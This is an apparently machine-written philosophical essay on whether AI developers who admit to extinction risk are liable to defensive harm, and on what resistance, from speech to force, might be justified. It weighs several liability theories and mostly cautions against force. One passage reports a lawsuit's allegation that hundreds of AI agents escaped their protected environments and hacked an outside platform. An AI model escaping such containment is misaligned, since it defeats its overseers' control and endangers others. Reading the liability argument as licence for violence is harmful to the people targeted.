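# Defensive Harm and Legitimate Resistance Against People Who Impose Extinction Risk Through AI

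## The question and the concepts it needs

Defensive harm is harm that one person does to another to avert a threat. Moral philosophers have long debated when it is permissible and how far it may go. Political philosophers have a related debate about resistance, which concerns what people may do, legally or illegally, about serious wrongs that their government allows. Both debates developed around familiar cases such as murderers, wars and racial segregation. Advanced AI raises a less familiar case because some of the people building it say it could end humanity but continue to build it.

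In the basic case, a company is training AI systems more capable than any before them. Its leaders openly say that the work might kill everyone, but they continue. A woman who has no connection to the company and never agreed to the risk asks what she may do about it.

Most of this is drawn from real events. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both companies wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) publicly agreed that they do believe this. A top researcher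 at the same company put the chance above 10%, according to CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). That month the two chief executives called for slower AI development, but not for a halt. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that experts do not agree on how likely a catastrophe is. A developer's admission is good evidence of what the developer believes, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

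Philosophers call what the company does risk imposition, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares it to a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The comparison is loose because the company, unlike the driver, does not ask the people it endangers, nobody knows the true probability in the AI case, and both the possible good and the possible loss are vastly greater.

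The missing consent is a real complaint, but it doesn't by itself show that imposing the risk is wrong. People impose tiny risks on strangers without their consent whenever they drive. And if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, as a patient can veto surgery, no such project could go ahead. Häggström grants this and asks instead for democratic consent, meaning elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He finds that this has not happened.

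### What she might do

The possible responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe, are these:

1. Speech: argument, petitions, authorised marches, campaigning for new laws.
2. Lawsuits: asking a court to award damages or to order the company to stop.
3. Boycott: refusing to buy from the company, and urging others to refuse.
4. Open law-breaking: nonviolent offences, such as a sit-in, by people who give their names and accept arrest.
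5. Property destruction: damage to things, with no intention of hurting anyone.
6. Force against persons: anything from physical restraint to killing.
7. Force by states: anything from a police seizure to a war.

The ranking is rough. State force comes last because states can do the most damage, but many people would find a lawful seizure by the police far easier to justify than a private assault. Illegal acts are not always more harmful than legal ones. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out, in an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, that a legal strike by ambulance workers can hurt people more than minor vandalism does. Writers also disagree about whether property damage counts as violence, and some treat it as a category of its own, neither violent nor nonviolent.

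The kind of justification a person needs changes down the list. Speech, lawsuits and boycotts need very little. Someone who openly breaks the law has to justify doing so despite whatever duty people have to obey it. Someone who destroys property also has to justify it to the owners, and someone who uses force against people has to justify it to those people, who have rights not to be hurt.

### How harm can be consistent with rights

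If people have strong rights against injury and death, anyone who defends using force against someone must explain what happens to that person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* gives an example of each of the two standard explanations.

In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading for five innocent people. A bystander, Engineer, can divert it down a side-track, where it will kill one person, Workman. Many philosophers think that Engineer may do so. Workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, but the good of saving five outweighs it. This is a lesser-evil justification, which permits infringing a right that still stands because doing so prevents a much greater harm. Because Workman keeps his right, a small net gain would not be enough, and many people think that someone in his position (or his family) has a claim to compensation. Some philosophers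 add, more controversially, that he may fight back.

In a case called Murder, Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy at Victim's success, and Victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it. He may do so because Attacker, in these circumstances, has no right against being killed. Attacker cannot complain, has no claim to compensation, and may not fight back. The greater good doesn't explain Victim's permission, since one person dies either way. Philosophers say that Attacker is liable to defensive harm, meaning that because of what he has done, he lacks the usual right against a certain harm that would avert a threat.

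Liability can therefore favour the option that does more harm in total. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan considers a victim who can save himself either by breaking the arm of the threatener (the person whose conduct poses the threat) or by causing a smaller injury to an innocent bystander. The victim ought to break the arm. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, argues that liability and lesser-evil justifications weigh the same considerations but require a different balance between them.

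The woman in the opening case could argue that the developers are liable, meaning that they have lost their right against some degree of harm. Or she could make a lesser-evil argument, that everyone keeps their rights but preventing extinction outweighs them. The lesser-evil argument seems almost too easy, because nearly any harm looks small compared with the loss of eight billion lives. It also doesn't depend on what anyone has done, so it would justify harming uninvolved people as readily as developers, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The liability argument is more selective about who may be harmed, but it needs an account of what makes a person liable, and philosophers disagree about whether that takes blame, responsibility for the threat, or merely causing it.

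### Liability, punishment and damages

Outside philosophy, "liable" suggests a courtroom. Defensive liability is a different thing from guilt, and different again from owing money.

Punishment responds to a past wrong, whereas defence requires a threat that someone can still avert. A case called Poison, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. Adversary has been poisoning Victim for weeks, Victim has already swallowed a lethal dose, and there is no antidote. Adversary may well deserve prison, but hurting her now would save nobody, so on the definition above she is not liable to defensive harm. Some theorists say instead that she is liable, but that harming her would be wrong because it would be pointless. Conversely, on several accounts, a person who is not to blame for a threat can still be liable to the harm that stops it. Calling an AI developer liable therefore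 does not mean that the developer deserves to suffer, and anger at past recklessness does not justify defensive harm.

A third question is whether developers owe damages. Under current American law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, AI developers have to pay only if they failed to take well-established precautions that the plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the harm. A developer could meet that standard and still impose a serious risk. Courts also award damages after the injury, and nobody would survive an extinction to claim them. Moreover, a claim to compensation does not include permission to use force. People whose houses the state demolishes for a new road are entitled to payment, but that does not entitle them to fight off the demolition crew.

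### What else a permissible defence needs

Liability alone never justifies defensive harm. The harm must also be proportionate, meaning not excessive in relation to the good it achieves. In a case called Slap, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Angela is in the wrong and is liable to some harm, but plainly not to being killed.

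Proportionality takes two forms, depending on whether the person harmed is liable to defensive harm. Suppose that Andy attacks Victor, and Victor can defend himself only with a grenade that will also hurt Billy, a bystander. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm Victor may do to Andy, who is liable to some harm, and wide proportionality limits how much he may do to Billy, who is liable to none. Victor is probably permitted to harm Andy more than Andy threatens to harm him, but the good he secures must considerably exceed any harm to Billy. Similarly, killing several members of a gang to save the one person they are trying to murder seems proportionate to many people, but killing one bystander is proportionate only if it saves considerably more than one person.

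Such weighing assumes that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. A developer who held this view might deny that human extinction is a harm that should be prevented, though the people who would die have not agreed to be replaced either.

The necessity condition rules out a harmful defence when a less harmful one would avert the threat about as well. If Victim can stop a killer by breaking his arm, Victim may not kill him. Only options that the defender actually has count, so a karate chop is irrelevant if Victim cannot do karate. Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is part of liability or a separate limit on what is permissible. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground?* gives an objection to making necessity part of liability: a murderer whose victim could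 have escaped, but chose to kill him instead, would seem to be entitled to fight back. Both sides agree that needless killing is impermissible. The condition is demanding for the woman in the opening case. If speech, litigation or legislation would reduce the danger about as well as force, force is wrong, however badly the company has behaved.

A possible further condition is legitimate authority, the standing to use force on behalf of others, which a lawful state may have and a private person may lack. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary defence requires anything like it. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the permission to defend others goes with the permission to defend oneself, at least against liable attackers, so once an attacker has lost the right not to be harmed, anyone suitably placed may act. Other writers require that the people being protected consent, or at least do not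 validly refuse. This requirement matters here because nearly all of the woman's action would be other-defence, the defence of people other than herself. She would be choosing on behalf of eight billion people who never agreed to her plan, which is much the same as her complaint against the company.

### Acting on evidence

In the cases so far, we have known the relevant facts, but real defenders have only their evidence. In a case called Mistake, a homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down nearby, rings her doorbell to ask to use the phone, and she aims a shotgun at the twin. Shooting may be permissible given her evidence, but it is not permissible given all the facts. Philosophers call the first kind of permissibility evidence-relative and the second fact-relative.

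Self-defence always involves some guesswork, because it comes before the act it is meant to prevent. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, complained that almost none of the vast literature dealt with how probable the feared act must be, or how good the evidence for it must be. More has appeared since, but most of the debate still concerns what is permissible given the facts. This gap is a problem for the AI case, where the probability itself is in dispute. Someone who used force over a risk that turned out to be negligible would be in the same position as the homeowner, having hurt a person who posed no such threat.

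### Disobedience and resistance

People often respond to a danger in ways that are not defence in this sense, such as civil disobedience. On the most widely accepted account, from the political philosopher John Rawls, civil disobedience is open, nonviolent and conscientious law-breaking that aims to change a law or policy. The people who engage in it usually accept the legal consequences to show respect for the law in general. Some break the law they object to, as Rosa Parks did on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Opponents of AI development can rarely do that, because they object to something the law permits, so their civil disobedience usually has to break some other law, such as the law of trespass.

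Uncivil disobedience is principled law-breaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. The term covers leaks and graffiti as well as sabotage and riots, so calling an act uncivil does not establish whether it is justified. The philosopher Candice Delmas includes both civil and uncivil disobedience in a broad idea of resistance that runs from lawful dissent to revolution, according to an LSE review (2019) of her book *A Duty to Resist*.

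Justifying resistance requires different arguments from justifying defensive harm. Civil disobedience is mainly a way of addressing the public. Its defenders cite the seriousness of the injustice, the failure of ordinary channels, and the good such protest does in a democracy. They do not need to show that anyone has lost a right against being harmed, because the protesters do not set out to harm anyone. A defensive act does not have to address the public, but to justify it, one must show that it averts or reduces a threat.

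A sit-in at the entrance to a data centre may succeed as civil disobedience even if work resumes the next morning, provided that voters or legislators take notice. It succeeds as defence only if it makes the catastrophe less likely, which a day's delay almost certainly does not. In court, the protesters might also raise the necessity defence, a legal plea that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. This plea is distinct from the moral condition on defensive harm that is also called necessity. A judge could reject the plea even if the sit-in was morally permissible, and accepting it would not license anything more forceful.

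## The case that knowing imposers of extinction risk are liable

To show that AI developers are liable, it isn't enough to point to the danger and the missing consent. The argument has to connect what the developers do, and what they know, with the loss of a right. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent or an adequate justification.
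2. The people who develop the most advanced AI systems expose everyone alive to such a risk.
3. Those people have not consented, and there is no adequate justification.
4. The developers act voluntarily and know that they are imposing the risk.
5. Anyone who voluntarily and knowingly threatens to violate other people's rights is liable to proportionate harm that would avert the violation.
6. So the developers are liable to some proportionate harm that would avert the risk.

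The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "some harm" might mean only a court order to stop work or the loss of equipment. The argument also leaves open who may impose the harm and whether something milder would be enough.

Experts dispute how large the risk is, and defenders of the developers can argue that imposing it is permissible. Even if the risk is serious and unjustified, the argument still depends on whether the developers know what they are doing in the relevant sense, whether knowing makes them liable, and whether people have rights against risk itself or only against harm.

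### What "knowingly" rests on

In criminal law, a person typically kills knowingly if he is practically certain that his act will cause death, and recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. The argument requires only that developers know they are imposing a risk of extinction, and some of the leading developers do. The leading developers do not claim to be practically certain that AI will kill everyone, so if it did, the accusation would be that they killed recklessly rather than knowingly.

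In the 2023 extinction statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic accepted the possibility of extinction from AI before they built their present systems, but the statement gives no probability. Later statements are more specific, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a lawsuit against several AI companies, collects some of them. Google DeepMind warned in an April 2025 paper that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence in most areas could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity". Later that year Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the insurance industry could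 cover.

A complaint is one side's case, and these quotations don't all mean the same thing. AI could go really badly without killing everyone. Companies also list dangers in their filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. An Anthropic researcher's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% is better evidence because it was specifically about AI killing all humans.

Some developers regard the risk they impose as serious, but not everyone in the industry necessarily does. An engineer who has read his colleagues' estimates and sincerely thinks them absurd knows only that others see a risk, though he may still be at fault for dismissing them. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments and hacked an outside platform, and that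 the company found out only days later. After an incident like that, a developer can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen a loss of control.

Developers' warnings count against them only as evidence of what they know. A silent company whose leaders privately held the same estimates would know just as much, so this argument does not treat a company as more liable for speaking openly.

What a developer believes matters a great deal, so we can distinguish three hypothetical developers. The *indifferent* developer thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance that his work will kill everyone, and does not care. The *accepting* developer gives the same estimate but believes the risk is worth taking, because AI could cure diseases or because someone less careful would otherwise build it first. The *sceptical* developer does the same work but sincerely thinks the risk is close to zero.

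### Four accounts of what makes a person liable

Philosophers mostly test accounts of liability on cases in which someone will die unless the defender acts. To match those cases, suppose for now that each of the developers is about to finish a system that will in fact kill everyone.

Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, argues that only culpable people are liable. On her account, an aggressor is liable if he forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will succeed unless the defender kills him first. A person is also liable if, without justification or excuse, he acts in a way he knows may make the defender believe these conditions are met. Her typical case is a man who points a gun at someone and says he is going to kill them.

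The main objection to the culpability account is that it exempts too many people from liability. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) imagines a conscientious driver who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. Freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with the driver inside. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, so he isn't liable on this account, yet many people think the pedestrian may defend herself.

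The indifferent developer is reckless without excuse, so he is liable. The accepting developer is a harder case because he thinks the risk is justified. If that belief is wrong but reasonable, he has an excuse, but he probably has none if he holds it mainly because his fortune depends on it. The sceptical developer is unaware of any serious risk, which makes him negligent at worst, and Ferzan's formula does not mention negligence.

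This creates a practical difficulty, because outsiders can't see what a developer believes. In a reply to an earlier version of Ferzan's view, McMahan points out that it requires the threatener to be culpable in fact, so a defender's reasonable belief that he is culpable would not be enough. A defender who mistook a developer's doubt about the risk for indifference to it might therefore harm a person who had kept all his rights.

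**Causation.** Judith Jarvis Thomson's account requires much less. She held that people are liable if they will violate someone's right not to be killed unless they are stopped, even if they are not at fault and are not acting. In a case called Ray Gun, the wind blows a woman, Falling Person, into a well where Victim is stuck. She will survive landing on him, but he will die unless he vaporises her first. Most people think that he may do so. Thomson explains this by saying that Falling Person has no right to kill Victim, so she has a duty not to, which she will breach if she lands on him.

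Critics reply that falling objects don't have duties. In a Carnegie Council interview, the philosopher Jonathan Quong compares an unconscious person who falls off a cliff to a boulder, and says that neither can violate anyone's rights. But people, unlike boulders, are moral agents, and they can fail in duties without choosing to, as when someone forgets a promise to meet a friend for lunch. A second objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to answer. Someone who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire seems liable. If agency doesn't matter, someone who blocks the way innocently must be liable too, but Thomson herself denied that innocent blockers are liable.

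On this account all three developers are equally liable, because their beliefs make no difference. This is awkward for the argument above, because its premise about knowledge is unnecessary if Thomson is right. A developer who could not have foreseen the catastrophe would be as liable as one who foresaw it and didn't care.

Michael Otsuka and Jeff McMahan take a middle position. McMahan holds that people are liable when their objectively unjustified action makes them morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. The conscientious driver is liable because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. He had terrible luck, but since either he or the pedestrian must now be harmed, it is fairer that he should be. The homeowner in Mistake, who aims a shotgun at a murderer's innocent twin, is liable for a similar reason,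 but Falling Person is not, because she made no choice.

It is hard to say how much foresight responsibility requires. In another of McMahan's cases, Cell Phone, a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill someone. McMahan thinks the caller is not liable, because phoning, unlike driving, is not a type of activity that imposes risks on others. But any phone call could set off a bomb, just as any careful driver could kill someone, and both are very unlikely, so a small difference in probability seems to decide whether a person keeps his right to life.

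Other critics think it unfair to hold people liable when they have done everything morality could ask of them given their evidence. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers with the case of an injured walker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and bandage his wounds. The walker acts rightly but still has to pay for the window. A person can therefore act permissibly and still owe something, though paying for a window is much less serious than suffering force. Bazargan accepts that the degree of responsibility should limit the degree of harm. He thinks the conscientious driver, who is barely responsible, is liable to substantial harm but not to death.

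The case against the indifferent and accepting developers is much stronger than the case against the driver, because they think they are running a risk of about one in ten, while the driver's risk is one in many millions. Some critics say that the pedestrian shares responsibility because she chose to walk near a road. Bazargan replies by setting the case in a poor village where cars almost never come, so going for a walk is not a gamble. Most people exposed to AI risk are like those villagers, except that they couldn't avoid the danger even by staying at home. A reader can therefore reject McMahan's verdict on the driver and still accept that these developers are liable.

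The accepting developer has one good reply if his evidence supports his belief that he must build AI before someone worse does. He could compare himself to the homeowner in a version of Mistake described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who believes that the man at her door will murder her child. Her evidence indicates that she is morally required to shoot, so it is odd to treat her as a gambler who chose to take a chance.

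Otsuka and McMahan may disagree about the sceptical developer. Otsuka's conditions for responsibility include awareness that one's activity is dangerous, which the sceptical developer lacks. McMahan requires only that the activity be of a type that people know, or can see, is risky, or that the agent ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk. People in the industry have warned of catastrophe so often that the sceptical developer probably meets McMahan's standard, although he would be less liable than the others.

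**Moral status.** Quong agrees that responsibility is necessary for liability but denies that it is sufficient. On his account, a threatener is liable only if he treats others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. Quong developed this account partly to explain why the homeowner in Mistake is liable and the conscientious driver is not. The homeowner's shot would be permissible only if the man at the door had lost his right to life, and he hasn't. The driver doesn't treat anyone as if they lacked a right they have. Careful driving greatly benefits everyone, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it, and the driver keeps his own rights even when the car goes out of control.

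David Clark objects, in a 2026 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that this leaves out too much. A threatener can be mistaken about whether he is endangering anyone without being mistaken about anyone's rights. Or he can wrongly believe that he has a lesser-evil justification, in which case he accepts that his victims have rights but thinks something outweighs them. Clark thinks both kinds of mistake can make a person liable.

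Clark's two examples closely resemble the sceptical and the accepting developer. The sceptical developer is wrong about the danger, and the accepting developer may be wrong about whether the benefits outweigh it. If Clark has read Quong correctly, only the indifferent developer is clearly liable on the moral status account. Quong could reply that his test concerns conduct, not private belief, and that someone who ignores strong evidence of danger to others fails to take their rights seriously. He would also have to decide whether AI development is enough like careful driving for people to have no right against it.

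The table lists the verdicts, still on the assumption that the system will kill everyone. "Liable" means liable to some harm, but not necessarily to every harm.

| Account | Indifferent developer | Accepting developer | Sceptical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Liable | Liable unless he has a justification or excuse | Not liable |
| Causation (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
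| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Liable to the greatest degree | Liable, probably to a lesser degree | Probably liable to a small degree for McMahan, not liable for Otsuka |
| Moral status (Quong) | Liable | Doubtful | Probably not liable |

Only the indifferent developer is liable on every account, so the argument is most secure against developers of that kind, but hardly anyone admits to being one. Judging by their public statements, the heads of the AI companies are more like the accepting developer, since they describe the danger and call for caution while continuing to build.

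### A risk that may come to nothing

We must now drop the assumption that the system will kill everyone. In the standard cases, the harm is already on its way. The car has left the road, or Falling Person is in the well. McMahan holds the driver responsible because the risk he took has become a threat to a particular pedestrian, and he doesn't suggest that pedestrians may destroy careful drivers' cars before any such threat arises.

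An AI developer is more like a driver who has just set out, although in a far more dangerous vehicle. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, there is a nine in ten chance that the developer will never hurt anyone. So on any account that makes liability depend on an actual threat, this developer is probably not liable.

This is hard to accept, because the pedestrian can see the car coming, whereas people might get no such warning from an AI system. If the threat becomes certain only when it is too late to stop, requiring an actual threat would rule out defence altogether. That is a reason to want an account on which risk is enough for liability, but it doesn't show that such an account is true.

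A person might be liable because he is to blame, even if he poses no actual threat. In another of McMahan's cases, a villain points a gun at you and slowly squeezes the trigger. You both reasonably believe that the gun is loaded, but it isn't. Most people think that you may shoot him, and it isn't obvious that you would be wronging him, even though he couldn't have hurt you. McMahan is inclined to agree that the villain is liable, but he can't find a principled limit to this kind of liability. If a failed attempt is enough, perhaps an intention is enough, or an attempt last month, or just being a nasty person. Like the villain, the indifferent developer is to blame even if his system turns out to be harmless. But he isn't trying to kill anyone, and the accepting developer hopes that nobody will die and may be working hard to make sure of that.

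Other philosophers let probability affect how much defensive harm is permissible. Peter Vallentyne, for example, proposes weighting a harm by how likely it is. McMahan similarly thinks narrow proportionality depends on how bad the threatened harm is, how probable it is without defensive action, and how culpable the threatener is. But a limit on the amount of defensive harm applies only to someone who is liable, so a developer whose risk would not have led to any harm could still ask why he was liable at all.

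### Rights against risk itself

One answer is that the risk violates people's rights whether or not it leads to harm. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) starts with a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so he suffers no injury or fear, but the man still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. Thomson had discussed such "pure" risk impositions, in which the risk never turns into harm. No amount of pleasure could have justified the act, the state could punish it, and the sleeper or a bystander could have used even extreme force to prevent it.

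It is hard to say exactly what this right is. If people have a right against every risk, then someone who makes toast violates his neighbour's rights, because there is a tiny chance of a fatal fire. The obvious fix is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain threshold. One of Smith's two objections to this is a variation on the revolver case. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now below the threshold, but it still seems permissible to stop him by force.

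The other problem concerns risks spread over many people. Someone can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond, with a one in a thousand chance of poisoning his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one in a million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. If those chances are independent, using the river will more likely than not poison someone. Yet each person's risk may be below the threshold, in which case using the river violates nobody's rights.

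Neither problem arises for the AI risk that worries developers. In an extinction everyone dies, so each person's risk is as large as the risk to humanity. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, each person's chance of dying is at least one in ten, not far below the one in six of ordinary Russian roulette. Even a chance of one in a thousand would be 500 times the threshold in Smith's example. A theory of rights against risk can be very unclear about small risks, such as those from toasters, and still cover this case if the estimates are roughly right.

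Developers might object that, unlike the man with the revolver, they don't intend to endanger anyone. David McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, thought this intent separated roulette from making toast. Smith disagrees. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on the sleeper. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger the sleeper, but his act is hardly any better. So the lack of bad intent doesn't settle whether developers are liable. AI developers may be pursuing something much more valuable than toast, but that helps the accepting developer only if the benefits justify the risk, which the argument's third premise denies.

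Smith's own solution separates two ideas of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on how abnormal circumstances would have to be for it to happen. A toaster fire usually means something has gone wrong, whereas a loaded revolver is working normally when it fires. It isn't clear which case AI resembles. If developers have no reliable way to control their systems, a catastrophe might happen without any malfunction.

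John Oberdiek objects to pure risks for a different reason, which is that they reduce a person's autonomy. Someone whose path runs through a hidden minefield has fewer safe choices than he thinks, even if he never steps on a mine. Smith replies that calling risk a kind of harm restates the puzzles about toast and thresholds without solving them. Still, Oberdiek's idea explains part of the complaint against AI developers, because people can't move away from the risk of extinction as they could from a dangerous factory.

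If people have a right not to be put at risk, the problem of timing largely disappears. A developer who starts a dangerous training run might not kill anyone, but he will certainly expose everyone to the risk, so a defender who stopped him would be preventing a violation that was otherwise certain. Only future exposure can justify force, because force can't undo past exposure. Being put at risk of death is also a lesser wrong than being killed, so it presumably justifies less force.

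It is also unclear whose evidence determines the risk. Given all the facts, the system either will kill everyone or won't, so there may be no one-in-ten risk for anyone to have a right against. The risk exists only relative to someone's evidence. If the developer's beliefs determine it, a sceptical developer imposes no serious risk. If the defender's beliefs determine it, anyone who is frightened enough acquires a right to use force. The most plausible standard is what a reasonable person would conclude from the available evidence, but reasonable people currently disagree about the risk from AI.

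### The neighbour's home-made reactor

"Apocalypse insurance" is the idea that AI companies should have to pay for the risk they impose on everyone else. In an online debate about it, one participant used an imaginary neighbour called Bob to illustrate when force might be justified. If you learn that Bob is planning to poison you, you needn't wait until he does it. If he lays dynamite against your fence because he thinks it looks impressive, you may stop him before he lights the fuse, even though he is on his own land. In a third case, Bob is building a nuclear reactor at home for scientific study. He means no harm, but he is much more confident than you are that he can avoid an accident, and much more willing to risk one. The participant thought you may use force if a reasonable person would be highly confident that the project had a high probability of seriously harming you, and that the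 same could in principle be true of AI.

Neither Bob's good intentions nor his confidence protects him from liability, which makes his example more useful than Russian roulette for thinking about accepting and sceptical developers. The example also suggests that Bob could avoid liability by publishing his safety precautions, inviting objections, and letting competent independent inspectors approve the project or shut it down. A reasonable neighbour would check with the inspectors before doing anything else.

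The comparison is weakest on the evidence. Engineers understand how reactors fail, and almost anyone would agree that a home-made one is dangerous. There is no such agreement about AI, and a one-in-ten chance is not obviously the "high probability" the example requires. The participant who proposed the comparison also thought that destructive action by a few people against an AI lab would probably backfire, and that persuasion was the only real option for now.

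### Liability without wronging anyone

Suppose, finally, that there is no right against pure risk. A developer who took the risk and happened to cause no harm would then have wronged nobody. He would also seem not to be liable on any of the four accounts, because they all assume that only someone who threatens to wrong others can be liable. Bowen and Goodrich argue in *In defense of no one* (2025) that this assumption is false. They propose instead that a person is liable only if his conduct is impermissible, all things considered. Conduct can be impermissible without wronging any particular person.

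Bowen and Goodrich's main example is Alma, who can conserve natural resources or deplete them. Depleting them would make life slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later. But the people living in the depleted world would not have existed had she conserved, and their lives are still worth living, so it is hard to say that she has wronged them. Bowen and Goodrich assume that depletion is nevertheless seriously impermissible, and they argue that Alma is liable to some harm to prevent it. If you could prevent it either by harming Alma or by equally harming an uninvolved person, Bea, you ought to harm Alma, and you wouldn't owe her compensation. A lesser-evil justification would give no reason to choose Alma over Bea. They briefly add a case in which Carol chooses to cause human extinction.

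Existing theories can explain why killing eight billion living people would wrong them. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and people who never exist can't have had their rights violated. Bowen and Goodrich's proposal makes it possible for that loss to contribute to liability. They also argue that consent doesn't always remove liability. On their view, if a man validly agrees to let someone kill him to spare a stranger ten hours of migraine, the killer is still liable to some harm, though not to death. If they are right, even a public vote in favour of AI development might not settle whether the developers were liable.

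Bowen and Goodrich's proposal could also support the argument against developers without that argument's first premise, because reckless risk-taking may be impermissible even if it violates no right. But they normally use "impermissible" to mean impermissible given all the facts, and in that sense a developer whose risk-taking happens to cause no harm may have done nothing impermissible. To cover such cases of pure risk, the proposal has to use the evidence-relative sense, impermissible given the available evidence, which they say is compatible with their view.

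Some philosophers will reject the proposal because they deny that Alma does anything wrong, and those who think that defence is essentially the enforcement of rights will say that there is nothing to enforce here. Acting impermissibly is also only a necessary condition for liability. Bowen and Goodrich don't claim that every impermissible act makes a person liable to serious harm, and they suggest that for minor wrongs the harm might be no more than being made to feel a little guilty. If building the system is permissible, all things considered, then on their view its developers are not liable to any harm for building it.

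## The case that they are not liable

The argument against the developers depends heavily on its third premise, that nothing adequately justifies the risk. A developer could reject that premise by saying that AI benefits everyone, including the people it endangers, or that if he stopped, someone more careless would build the same system. A few people hold the stranger view that AI systems might be worthy enough successors to humanity to justify the risk.

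### A practice that benefits everyone

Quong's treatment of careful driving shows how shared benefits could protect a developer from liability. Quong argues that nobody has a right that others refrain from careful driving, because the practice meets three conditions. Its risks don't fall much more heavily on some groups than on others. The harm is a side effect, since drivers don't need a pedestrian's death to get where they are going. And the risk is acceptably small given the benefits, which extend to people without cars, who still take buses and buy goods that arrive by truck. If the car goes out of control, Quong thinks a threatened pedestrian may kill the driver, even though the driver keeps his rights, because people may give their own lives some priority over a stranger's. The driver may fight back for the same reason.

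AI development seems to meet the first two conditions. Extinction would kill everyone, including developers, and nobody is trying to cause it. Developers hope AI will cure diseases and make nearly all goods cheaper, which would benefit even people who never use a computer. If that is enough, the people exposed have no right that developers stop, and a developer who works carefully is not liable even if the system turns out to be lethal.

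The comparison with driving fails because the risk is too large. Quong's claim covers only types of act with a sufficiently low chance of harming others, and the accepting developer's own estimate is one in ten. Someone with a terminal illness might welcome those odds for a cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old probably would not. If the evidence supported a risk closer to that of driving, developers would have a good defence.

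The philosopher Helen Frowe thinks Quong's reasoning is wrong even about driving, because he measures the risk of one particular journey but counts the benefits of driving in general. She argues that each act needs its own justification. A driver on an icy road can't excuse himself by saying that driving is usually safe, so it is odd to let him cite other people's bus rides and deliveries as benefits of his trip to the cinema. In one of her cases, an explosion at a power station has caused dangerous surges of electricity. A surgeon can save a patient only by switching on the light in the operating theatre, which has a 1% chance of burning someone nearby. The surgeon may switch it on, but a man who wants some light in his hallway may not run the same risk on the grounds that switching on lights sometimes saves lives.

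By the same reasoning, a company has to justify training its next system by what that system would add, not by the good that earlier systems do in hospitals. A single very capable system might cure more diseases than all the earlier ones together, but the developer should count only the benefits that people couldn't get from safer systems, or from the same system a few years later when someone has made it safer. During such a delay, people would die of diseases the system could have cured. Still, most of the benefits that developers promise would be worth having in ten years, and extinction can't be reversed.

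### Responsibility for a permissible risk

Even if building the system is permissible given the evidence, McMahan would hold the developer liable if the system were about to kill people, just as he holds the conscientious driver liable. Burri (2020) argues in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* that responsibility for a permissible risk is not enough to make someone liable.

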